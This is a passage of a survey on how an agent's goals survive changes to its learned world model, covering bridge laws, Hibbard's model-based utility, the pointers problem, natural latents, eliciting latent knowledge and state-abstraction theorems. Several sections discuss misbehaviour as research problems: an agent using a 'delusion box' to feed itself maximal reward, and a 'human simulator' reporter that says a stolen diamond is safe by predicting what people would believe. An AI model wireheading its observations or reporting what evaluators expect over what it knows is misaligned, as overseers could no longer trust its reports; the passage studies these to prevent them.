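It doesn't apply to agents that actually replace their representation, such as the robot that Doncieux and colleagues describe. A utility function written for the robot's old states assigns no values to the new ones. Its raw sensor readings stay the same, but an objective that refers only to them brings back the problem of the camera pointed at the ceiling. The agent could instead keep its first model forever and use it only to judge outcomes. But it would plan in the new model, so it would still need φ to translate the results of those plans.

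Suppose a neural network world model's latent is a list of 32 numbers both before and after further training. A reward function that takes 32 numbers will accept the new latents, whatever they now represent. It will keep returning numbers, just as it did when the two confidence values for the coffee cup changed places. The objection is correct that the function stays defined, but this can also make the failure hard to notice. In the corridor, by contrast, a program with no utility for the fifth cell would stop with an error, and an engineer would notice.

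An agent might protect its own goal. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might produce an agent that cares about diamonds, though not necessarily one that maximises them. In the debate over *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a defender of shard theory argued that an agent that chooses actions because they lead to diamonds would refuse to adopt a goal that doesn't lead to them. That argument assumes the agent can recognise diamonds in its predictions. If a new model makes those predictions, the agent first needs a working translation of its diamond concept into that model.

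### Changes of grain and deeper changes

The corridor gains a cell, while the diamond agent's physics turns out to be fundamentally wrong. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that these two kinds of change need different remedies.

Some changes alter only a model's level of detail. For example, an old model might describe water as molecules, and a new one as hydrogen and oxygen atoms. The easiest cases have a *bridge law*, which identifies something in one theory with something in another, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. If bridge laws cover everything the old model describes, each new state translates into exactly one old state, so every column of φ contains a single 1.

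Other changes of grain connect one old category to many new ones, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Pain is the usual example, because different patterns of brain activity may produce it in different people. The map φ allows this, since many columns can point to the same row, but the agent has to know which columns belong there. Pärnpuu gives the example of blue eyes. An agent that has learned of only one genetic cause won't know to look for others. Similarly, a robot told not to cause pain could hurt someone whose pain took a form it hadn't learned.

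Pärnpuu also classifies *incommensurability* under grain, though it seems to be a deeper kind of change. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that when one general theory replaces another, words such as "mass" may survive with a new meaning that has no logical relation to the old one. Some goals are easier to translate than others, although Feyerabend's argument would make all translation hopeless. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same positions for the planets, so a goal about where a planet is carries over well. A goal of ringing two distant bells at the same instant is harder to translate. In Einstein's theory, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether the bells rang together, so somebody has to choose which observer's clock to use. Theorems on abstraction give more precise conditions for which goals survive.

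Some categories in an old model refer to nothing real. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval machine built to get rid of witches because its makers believe that witches cause disease. If it learns about bacteria, it ought to conclude that there are no witches. De Blanc's criterion would prevent this. One of its terms takes the old model's predictions as true and measures how far the new model's translated predictions diverge from them. If no new state translated into "a witch is present", the new model would give zero probability to something that was possible under the old model, and the divergence would be infinite. The best-scoring map must therefore translate some real situation into "a witch is present". De Blanc expected the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but the old model in this example includes witches, which never existed.

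A new model can also cover more of the world at the same level of detail. Pärnpuu places the corridor agent in a grid of four rows, each four cells long, where it can still move only left and right. It can reach the right end from any row. Then the top row gains a fifth cell while the agent is in the row below. "The right end" might now mean the end of the agent's own row or the rightmost cell of the whole grid, which it can't reach. Pärnpuu suggests simulating how well the agent would do under the old model and the new one, and keeping whichever works better. This requires a measure of success that the change hasn't affected, and Pärnpuu admits that a damaged measure might still produce plausible scores.

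Pärnpuu argues that even agents that choose their own goals, and so have no fixed goal to preserve, need their current goal to stay connected to their actions and the results. If a robot spends a week learning to reach a shelf and rebuilds its states every night, "reach the shelf" has to keep its meaning for at least that week, and whatever people want from the robot has to last longer.

In 2011, the researcher Stuart Armstrong informally ranked the dangers of a failed translation in a table that Pärnpuu reproduces. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the utility function is so scrambled that the agent can't influence it. He rated it highest if the function has picked up a lot of noise, because the change would be hard to detect. Even the small distortion in the corridor could escape notice. Someone who checked only how often the agent stood in cell 2 would see no difference, because the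 agent is there on every other move both before and after the change.

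## Proposals for goals that refer to a model not yet learned

De Blanc's map carries utilities from an old model to a new one, so someone must already have assigned utilities in the old model. A developing agent has no model yet when people write its objective, so they have to describe what they want and rely on some procedure to find it in whatever model the agent later learns.

### Describing the goal first and finding it later

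Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed such a procedure. (It is the source of the belief-state reward that Everitt and colleagues discuss.) His agent keeps a history h of its actions and observations and looks for the program q that best explains them, weighing fit against simplicity:

q₀ = the q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that the program q would produce the observations h, and |q| is the program's length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

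The winning program also has internal variables. One possible record of their values over time is an internal history z, and several such records may fit the same h. The utility of h is an average over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

In the kitchen, z might record where the coffee is at each moment. If a history is worth 1 when it contains no spill and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the robot's confidence that nothing has spilled.

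Designers can't write the utility function u_q₀ in advance because the model it refers to, q₀, hasn't been learned yet. They instead write a *specification*, such as a name, a photograph or a verbal description, and an algorithm matches it to some structure in the learned model. Hibbard imagines an agent whose utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. He assumes that matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe them.

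Until time step M, the agent follows a *training utility function*, which rewards it for learning a good model. At M it switches to the mature function above. The agent might choose M itself by checking how accurate its predictions have become.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. They argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would use the box to receive the maximum reward at every step. A robot that points its camera at the ceiling also controls what it observes, though more crudely.

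Hibbard tested his design on a world with three hidden on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, except that one time in a hundred the result is flipped. The agent has one sensor that shows s and another that shows v. It can also switch on a delusion box and make both sensors show any values it chooses. Its goal is to set one of its actions, a, equal to the environment variable that neither sensor shows.

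During training, the sensors usually cycle through seven pairs of readings. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven positions. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes at the right place, so something behind the sensors must have tracked the position. The shortest program that fits has three hidden variables. Hibbard checked this by searching 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true ones reproduced the cycle.

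At step M, the matching algorithm searches for a variable that neither sensor shows and finds r. From then on, utility is 1 when a equals r in the agent's model. Since r is always the previous value of s, an agent that watches its sensors can be right every time. After one step with the box on, it would have to infer the s it missed and would be right 99 per cent of the time. Keeping the box on longer would bring it closer to guessing, so it leaves the box off. In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent sees. The agent earns an average of 0.875 per step by watching the sensors and 0.5 by keeping the box on.

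The agent avoids the box because its world is unpredictable. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation and so would have no reason to avoid the box. He offers the two examples as demonstrations and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

### When the match fails or changes

The specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. Hibbard admits that the agent would then fail, or would have to keep learning in the hope of finding a match. He therefore limits the approach to environments that designers know something about, and he expects designers to know enough about the physical world.

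Even if they do, a correct match at step M may not last. Hibbard thinks that agents in most real settings should keep learning after M, and he notes that the specification may then match a different structure. He doesn't pursue this, but his example shows how it could happen. Suppose the agent discovers a fourth hidden variable that causes the rare errors in s. Its predictions improve, but two variables now fit the description "not shown by either sensor". If its makers then add a sensor that shows r, only the new variable fits. The agent would start to pursue a different goal without any program reporting an error.

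Hibbard proves that his agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function, provided that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't read or alter its program. The proof gives no protection here, because learning has changed what the specification refers to without the agent rewriting anything.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) returns to the danger that a system may depart from its designers' intentions as it and humanity evolve. Hibbard proposes an agent that models itself and uses that model to keep its utility function consistent with its definition. He also argues that future AI will learn models too complex for people to understand, and imagines a company whose server models the relationships of billions of customers. If he is right, people won't be able to check a match by reading the model.

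### The pointers problem

Hibbard assumes that John Smith exists and that the agent's model will contain him. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers what happens without that assumption. He treats a person as an ideal reasoner who infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from sense data and cares about these inferred things. Mathematically, the person's utility is a function of *latent variables*, the unobserved variables in the person's own model.

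Some of those variables may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. Since ghosts don't exist, no state of the world fulfills this wish. Pärnpuu's witch-hunting machine had a similar problem, but there the machine had the mistaken model, while here the person the AI is meant to help has it. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will predict badly, but if it uses its own, it may have no variable for what the person values.

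The AI can't solve this problem just by asking people what they prefer. Suppose it shows people pictures from possible worlds and learns from their rankings. A genocide in a remote country may not appear in any of the pictures, so people would rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves, the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

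The AI could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they would have to foresee the consequences, and their model of the world might be unable to represent some of the actions. Wentworth doubts that a premodern thinker could have judged genetic engineering. The AI can't rely on watching what people do either, because someone may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices can't reveal that concern.

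Wentworth calls the task of finding what a model's variables correspond to the *pointers problem*. For a developing agent, this correspondence also has to hold as the agent rebuilds its model. Wentworth thinks many ordinary concepts have counterparts in other models. For example, trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

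### Concepts that different learners might share

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* extends this idea to concepts in general. *Natural Abstraction*, a LessWrong entry, divides it into two claims. The first is that most systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their state, and that people's high-level concepts are these summaries. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. If both are true, a robot that learned by itself would probably arrive at something like "cup" and keep it through later changes.

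Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such a concept must carry over. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who could also be one robot before and after it rebuilds its model. Both assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

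- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent.

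Suppose that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, redundancy makes it part of what X₁ and X₂ share, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything it has in common with X₂. For Alice to be certain, her latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone.

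For the kitchen robot, let X₁ be the view from a side camera and X₂ the view from above. Both show where the cup is, so any new model that accounts for what the two views share must retain the cup's position. If the cup is opaque, only the overhead view shows how full it is. A new model could meet the theorem's conditions by storing just the side view, but the robot would then lose track of the coffee level.

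The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin. Both batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

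The strict version of redundancy requires each observation to determine the latent. A weaker, *stochastic* version requires only that once one observation is known, the other gives no further information about the latent. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's attempted proof that an approximate latent of the weaker kind implies one of the strict kind.

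In 2026, language models helped produce a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that if a weaker latent exists, so does a strict one whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the weaker one's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and later proofs reduced it to 96. Another proof showed that it can't be below 1.948. At 96, a weaker latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a strict one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost enough to lose the answer to a yes-or-no question. This settles the theoretical question, but a safety engineer would need a much smaller multiple.

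A robot's model also contains many latents. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with models in which each latent contributes to a particular group of observations. If two such models are perfectly organised according to the theory's measure, each latent in one, together with the broader latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other.

Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that gives some theoretical support for convergence in neural networks. It shows that two deep linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can analyse fully, end up with the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and training data. This is surprising because most of the equally good solutions don't have this property. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down. And a rotation can change every coordinate, so a reward function written for one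 network could still give the wrong rewards when applied to the other.

### Objections to natural abstractions

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Evidence that two networks have similar concepts supports the first claim without showing that those concepts are natural latents. Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticise the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

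Another objection is that today's AI systems may share concepts because they learn from the same human photographs, text and code. A machine that senses the world at a different scale might form different ones. This is a serious concern for a robot that starts from its own sensors, though a household robot would at least encounter cups and people at the human scale.

Critics also point out that the world contains far too many natural latents, including one for every obscure species of microbe, and that the theory doesn't pick out the ones people care about. One reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, which would help to rank them. But people also care about small, local things, such as one person's health.

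The theorem requires the two learners to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, so it covers a robot that reorganises what it knows, but not one that learns its old predictions about those observations were wrong. It guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Asking the model what it knows

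Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu took up this search for a translation in a 2021 Alignment Research Center (ARC) report, calling the problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In their main example, a predictor forecasts what the cameras in a vault will show if the vault's machinery carries out a plan. People want to know whether the diamond inside will still be there. They train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer this question from the predictor's internal activity, using cases they can label with confidence.

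Two different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. The two agree whenever people label the cases correctly. But suppose a plan would let a thief swap the diamond for a perfect-looking copy. The predictor may represent the swap, in which case the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator would still report that it is safe.

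Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define a truthful answer as one that matches the world, and an honest answer as the most probable value under the agent's own model. An agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

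They then prove two results about this approach. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the maximum reward in all conditions learns to predict the evaluator, mistakes included. If the evaluator is perfect during training but makes mistakes in some other situation, training may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator. In one example, an AI learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference appears only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

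The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that success can't be guaranteed for training methods that don't favour any one of several agents that perform equally well. Real training favours some networks over others, so its success depends largely on which kind of reporter it favours. Training that favours simple reporters could produce the wrong kind, because translating from a huge and sophisticated predictor may be more complicated than imitating a person.

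Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem for an agent that builds its own states. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Their results show that ELK is difficult even when no translation between ontologies is needed.

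### Attempts on language models

Some evidence suggests that models hold knowledge they don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings from 2022 that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can, without labelled answers, find directions in a model's internal activity that track truth.

Its own method trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and includes the quality level in the input. People would then request the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will learn how answers change as evaluation improves and will extend the trend. But people have no ideal evaluator to train with, so the model might instead extend the trend to an unusually careful human who still misses the swapped diamond.

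The main result of Friedl and colleagues concerns training that depends only on behaviour, which leaves room for methods that look inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) looks for a direction v in the model's activity that carries the hidden knowledge. It then adds a multiple of that direction while the model answers a question:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activity at one layer, and λ sets the strength of the push. The method's designers choose the λ that gives the most correct answers on a small set of questions for which they already know what the model knows. They therefore calibrate the method on cases that people can check, as in ARC's original problem. In a developing agent, engineers would also have to find v again whenever further training changed what it represents. Probes in trained agents have the same problem.

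### An argument that a general solution would prove too much

Some researchers responded to ARC by arguing that no automatic method could solve the problem from a limited set of easy examples. They require such a method to be *safe*, meaning that its reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, and *helpful*, meaning that the reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy set.

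A method that meets both requirements can be repeated. Because the reporter's yes answers are always right, people can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. The argument's proponents didn't prove that the process would ever get there, and they found no formal contradiction.

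They think the outcome is implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people want it for. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve, because its molecules would have the opposite handedness and it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A method that treats the two cases differently must have some information about people's values, yet its training data consisted only of factual questions with clear answers. A method that stops before it reaches such cases also needs a way to determine where to stop.

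Critics replied that the argument changes its subject, beginning with questions that have clear answers and ending with cases where the meaning of the question is disputed. The assumption that a useful predictor can always be found becomes more demanding as the set of cases grows, and there was already good reason to doubt it for the disputed cases. The proponents answered that anyone who rejects the conclusion must give up one of three things: the true boundary between yes and no, the safety requirement, or the ability to go further each time.

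The last of these seems the easiest to give up. A reporter that extended the easy set a long way and then stopped would still be valuable, because in many cases the diamond has clearly gone but no human could tell. The safety requirement is also stricter than what machine learning usually achieves. If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of being free of errors, the chance of fifty error-free rounds in a row would be only about 61 per cent. The proponents suspect that their argument would hold under a weaker requirement, but they haven't shown it.

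Another critic suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". An AI that carried out only plans that received a clear "yes" could protect the diamond without deciding every borderline case. The reporter would still have to detect that the mirror-image dog was unlike its examples, even though a person who knew nothing about the handedness of molecules would call the dog healthy. A developing robot would also keep discovering new kinds of plan, and whenever the reporter answered "ambiguous", the robot would have to ask someone or abandon the plan.

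## Theorems on which goals survive abstraction

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a translation between two models exists, but someone still has to find it. An agent that builds each new set of states from the previous one can record the translation as it goes. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes such an agent and proves which goals it can plan for at each level of abstraction.

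### Skills that determine the states

The agent starts in a base MDP, M₀, which has the most detailed states. It learns options there, then builds the symbols it needs to plan with them. These symbols form a smaller state space, M₁. The agent looks for further options in M₁, builds M₂ from them, and so on. Konidaris calls this a *skill-symbol loop*.

A symbol names a test that each state passes or fails, and it stands for the set of states that pass. To plan to grasp a cup and then lift it, the agent has to know which states grasping could lead to and whether lifting can start from all of them. For each option, it therefore needs a symbol for the states where the option can start, plus whatever symbols it takes to work out where the option can end. Konidaris and two colleagues proved in 2014 that these symbols are necessary and sufficient for planning with a given set of options.

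One of his examples is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It begins with five motor skills, and its first symbols include whether the gripper is in position around the apple. The robot then combines skills that always follow one another. It ends up with a single skill, "swap-apple", and two symbols, one for each box the apple can be in, so the gripper no longer appears in its states.

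Once the agent has its skills, a designer has nothing left to decide about the symbols, so people's objective affects the symbols only if it influenced which skills the agent learned. Each new high-level skill also brings a new representation, so an agent that keeps learning skills keeps changing its states. Working agents of this kind exist, including a robot in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) that finds its own goals.

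### Stating a goal in the agent's terms

The *grounding operator* turns an abstract state back into the set of states that it stands for one level down. Applying it j times to a state at level j gives a set of base states, and G₀ denotes this whole chain of steps. People pose a task as two sets of base states: B, where the agent might start, and G, where it should finish. To plan at level j, the agent has to find sets of abstract states b and g such that

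B ⊆ G₀(b) and G₀(g) ⊆ G

The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside". The set b must cover every possible start, and every base state that g stands for must be an acceptable finish, because a plan that reaches g could end in any of them. Konidaris proves that the agent can solve the task at level j exactly when such a b and g exist and a workable plan leads from every state in b to some state in g. A match at one level also guarantees a match at every lower level, so the agent starts at the top level and works down.

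He tests this on Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi carries a passenger around a grid of 25 squares with four coloured depots. A base state records the positions of the taxi and the passenger and whether the passenger is on board. This gives 650 states, 625 (25 × 25) with the passenger outside the taxi and 25 with the passenger inside.

Konidaris wrote the options for this example by hand. At the first abstract level, the taxi can drive to any depot, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down. This leaves 20 states, all with the taxi at a depot, of which 16 have the passenger outside the taxi and 4 have the passenger inside. At the next level, each option takes the passenger to a particular depot, leaving four states, one for each depot where the passenger can be.

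The table shows the average planning times for three tasks, all of which start with the passenger at the blue depot.

| Goal | Most abstract level that can state it | Time with the hierarchy | Time with base states and options | Time with base states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger at the red depot | 4 states | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| The same, with the taxi at the yellow depot | 20 states | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
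| Passenger at square (1, 4), away from the depots | 650 states | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

At the top level, "passenger at red" covers four base states, one for each depot where the taxi might be. Only one of them has the taxi at yellow, so G₀(g) does not lie inside G, and the agent must move down to the level with 20 states. The goal at square (1, 4) fails at both abstract levels because none of their states puts the passenger there. The agent then plans in the base space, and searching the higher levels makes it about 28 milliseconds slower than an agent with no hierarchy.

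If a goal is any set of base states, the top level can express only 2⁴ = 16 goals exactly, the middle level about a million, and the base space 2⁶⁵⁰ (a 196-digit number). The agent can detect when a level can't express a goal, because it finds no match there, and it then tries a more detailed level. A reward function on a neural network's latent provides no such check.

### Lost groundings and unseen routes

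That safeguard depends on the *grounding classifiers*, the tests for which base states each symbol covers. If each option has a fixed set of end states, the agent can build a graph with a node for each option and a link wherever one option can follow another. It can then plan by finding a path through the graph, and Konidaris points out that it can discard the classifiers.

An agent that chooses its goals from its own abstract states would still work without the classifiers. But a person who wanted to give it a new goal couldn't check whether G₀(g) lies inside G, because nothing would record which node means "passenger at red". An engineer could run each option and watch where it ends, but this would only sample the states that a symbol covers. Designers who expect to add objectives later should therefore keep the classifiers.

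The classifiers can also be wrong. If one misses a base state that a symbol covers, an unsafe g may appear to lie inside G.

The matching condition is also limited because it covers only where a plan starts and ends. Suppose people add a rule that the taxi must not cross the central square because there is a school there. At the level with 20 states, driving to the red depot is a single action, and the taxi is always at a depot before and after it, so no state at that level has the taxi in the square. A plan could therefore meet the condition and still break the rule.

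Checking every abstract state in the plan wouldn't help, since the taxi crosses the square in the middle of an option. The agent would have to trace each option's route through the base states, or store a list of the base states each option might pass through. If it finds that an option breaks the rule, it also has to relearn that option, which may change the agent's symbols again.

### Merging states that behave alike

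Other theorems start from the reward and establish when an agent can merge states without losing any of it. The strictest kind of merging is *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains, two states are bisimilar when every action gives them the same immediate reward and the same chances of moving to each group of merged states. For every action a and every group C,

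R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ p(s′ | s₂, a), adding over all s′ in C

De Blanc's pair of maps uses an approximate form of this idea, with sensor readings in place of rewards.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for finding these groups. It first groups states with the same rewards. It then splits any group in which an action takes two members to some other group with different probabilities, and repeats this until no splits remain. The result has the fewest groups that meet the conditions, and an exact solution to the smaller problem is also an exact solution to the original.

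The paper's example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, which give eight possible states. The reward depends only on A, and the next value of A depends on A and B. The algorithm sorts the states into three groups, which are those where A is true, those where A is false and B is true, and those where both are false. C no longer appears in the model. If C records whether the robot has scratched the floor, the reduced model is still perfect for earning the original reward, but it can't represent a scratch.

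The algorithm accepts any initial grouping, so designers can protect a distinction simply by including it in that grouping. If they separate scratched from unscratched floors at the start, no later step will merge them, even if scratches don't yet affect the reward. But they have to think of scratches before the agent builds its states.

Less strict rules allow more states to be merged. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the rules researchers had proposed into five types, which Abel (2020) lists in order in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Several use Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each rule in the table allows every merger that the rules above it allow.

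| What merged states must have in common | Is the best policy on the merged states always optimal? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| Q* for every action | Yes |
| The best action and its Q* | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare three of these rules in a grid world where each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour, at a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves Q* for every action keeps X, Y and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value drops the colour, because changing it never helps. One that preserves only the best action keeps just X, and planning with it in a new task gives a suboptimal policy.

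Dropping the colour from the state is harmless until somebody forbids the agent's preferred action. The agent then needs to compare its other actions, and it may have merged states in which those actions have very different results. Keeping Q* for every action helps, but those values are still calculated as if the agent could take the forbidden action on later steps.

### How much an approximate merge can cost

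States in a real environment are rarely identical in any of these ways. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let an agent merge states that are nearly alike. In one version, it can merge two states if their values of Q* differ by at most ε for every action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and let V_φ(s) be the expected return when the agent follows the best policy it found for the merged states. Then

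V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first shows that merging shifts the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent might overrate a poor action and underrate the best one, each by that amount, so a single choice can lose up to twice that much value. Repeating such mistakes over all future steps multiplies the loss by up to 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the agent keeps at least 8 of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, but the same ε gives a bound of 200, which is useless. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of 100, the agent could merge states only if their values differed by 0.00005 or less.

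An agent can compare states by their rewards and transition probabilities without first solving the problem, which it would have to do to compare them by Q*. But small differences in probability can add up over many states, and the bound for this method grows with the number of states. For a problem as large as Taxi, with 650 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.0000085. The bound describes the worst case, and Abel and colleagues found in simulations that agents could merge many states with little loss, but a designer who wants a guarantee can't rely on those results.

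A small loss in expected return can also reflect a small chance of a serious accident. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending all future reward. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the action's value by at most 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may merge a state where the danger exists with one where it doesn't.

An agent that keeps rebuilding its states could also group them differently from one rebuild to the next, even though nothing in the world has changed. Suppose three states have values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for the same action, and ε is 0.01. The agent may merge the middle state with either neighbour but can't put all three together. Abel analyses an alternative that sorts values into bins of fixed width. It has a similar loss bound, and the same values always produce the same groups.

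These results cover only the merging of states, but Konidaris's agent also replaces its actions with options. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, combining state and action abstractions still allows near-optimal policies, including in a hierarchy.

### Objectives that arrive later

Each of these guarantees applies to the reward used to decide which states to merge. Suppose a robot earns reward only for delivering cups, and it merges full cups with half-full ones because they are equally easy to deliver. The robot loses no reward by merging them, so the guarantee is perfect. People then add a correct reward for avoiding spills. Carrying a cup quickly now earns 1 if it is half full and 0 if it is full, because a full cup spills. Carrying it slowly earns 0.6 in both cases.

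The robot can't tell full cups from half-full ones, so the reward in its merged state is an average over both. If nine cups in ten are half full, carrying quickly earns 0.9 on average and carrying slowly earns 0.6, so the robot carries every cup quickly and spills every full one. A robot that could distinguish the cups would average 0.96, so the loss is only 0.06 per cup. Someone who looked only at average reward might not notice that the robot had failed at the new objective whenever it mattered.

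No abstraction that merges states can preserve every possible objective, because somebody could care about the difference between any two merged states. Designers therefore have to decide which later objectives they want the agent to be able to represent.

One approach is to keep everything the agent can affect. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to open door A. A bisimulation based on that task retains only door A, so the robot can't use it to open door B. The paper's method learns how the environment works and keeps all the variables the robot can control. This suits rules against side effects, since any side effect is a change to something the robot can affect. But it gives up much of the compression, because a household robot can affect nearly everything in the house.

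In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) instead start with a list of outcomes that tasks might reward, and merge two states when the agent predicts the same outcomes from both. They prove that a policy can transfer without loss between tasks in which a fixed plan works as well as reacting to each state. People can decide later how bad a coffee spill is, but only if the list includes "coffee on the floor".

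Designers can also use sample tasks to find out which variables matter. Walsh and colleagues propose keeping any variable that was relevant in at least one sample. They warn that this may fail when there are few samples or the new task is rare, which is a serious weakness for safety rules because they often concern rare events. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further and treats every possible state as a goal. The resulting representation is sufficient for any later reward that depends only on the state, but the agent can no longer ignore a difference just because a particular task doesn't need it.

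Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, study agents that plan with skills. Their abstraction must retain enough information to predict whether each skill can start and which base states it will lead to. They leave the reward out of this requirement so that the agent can reuse its model for later tasks. They prove that the value of a plan in the abstract model equals its average value over the base states that the abstract state might stand for.

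This works well for an objective about where a skill ends, because the model still predicts those base states in full. It works less well for keeping the taxi away from the school. Two starting points may share an abstract state because both lead to the red depot, even though only one route passes the school. The model then preserves only the average penalty for the two routes, so it can't be used to tell which one to avoid. The guarantee also covers only the skills the agent already has, and a new rule may require a new skill.

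### Goals that define the states

If every abstraction serves some goals better than others, an agent could start with a goal and derive its states from that goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) develop this view as a theory of how people and animals think. They take it from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things because those things serve the same purpose. To a thirsty person, for instance, various objects count as cups because a person can drink from them.

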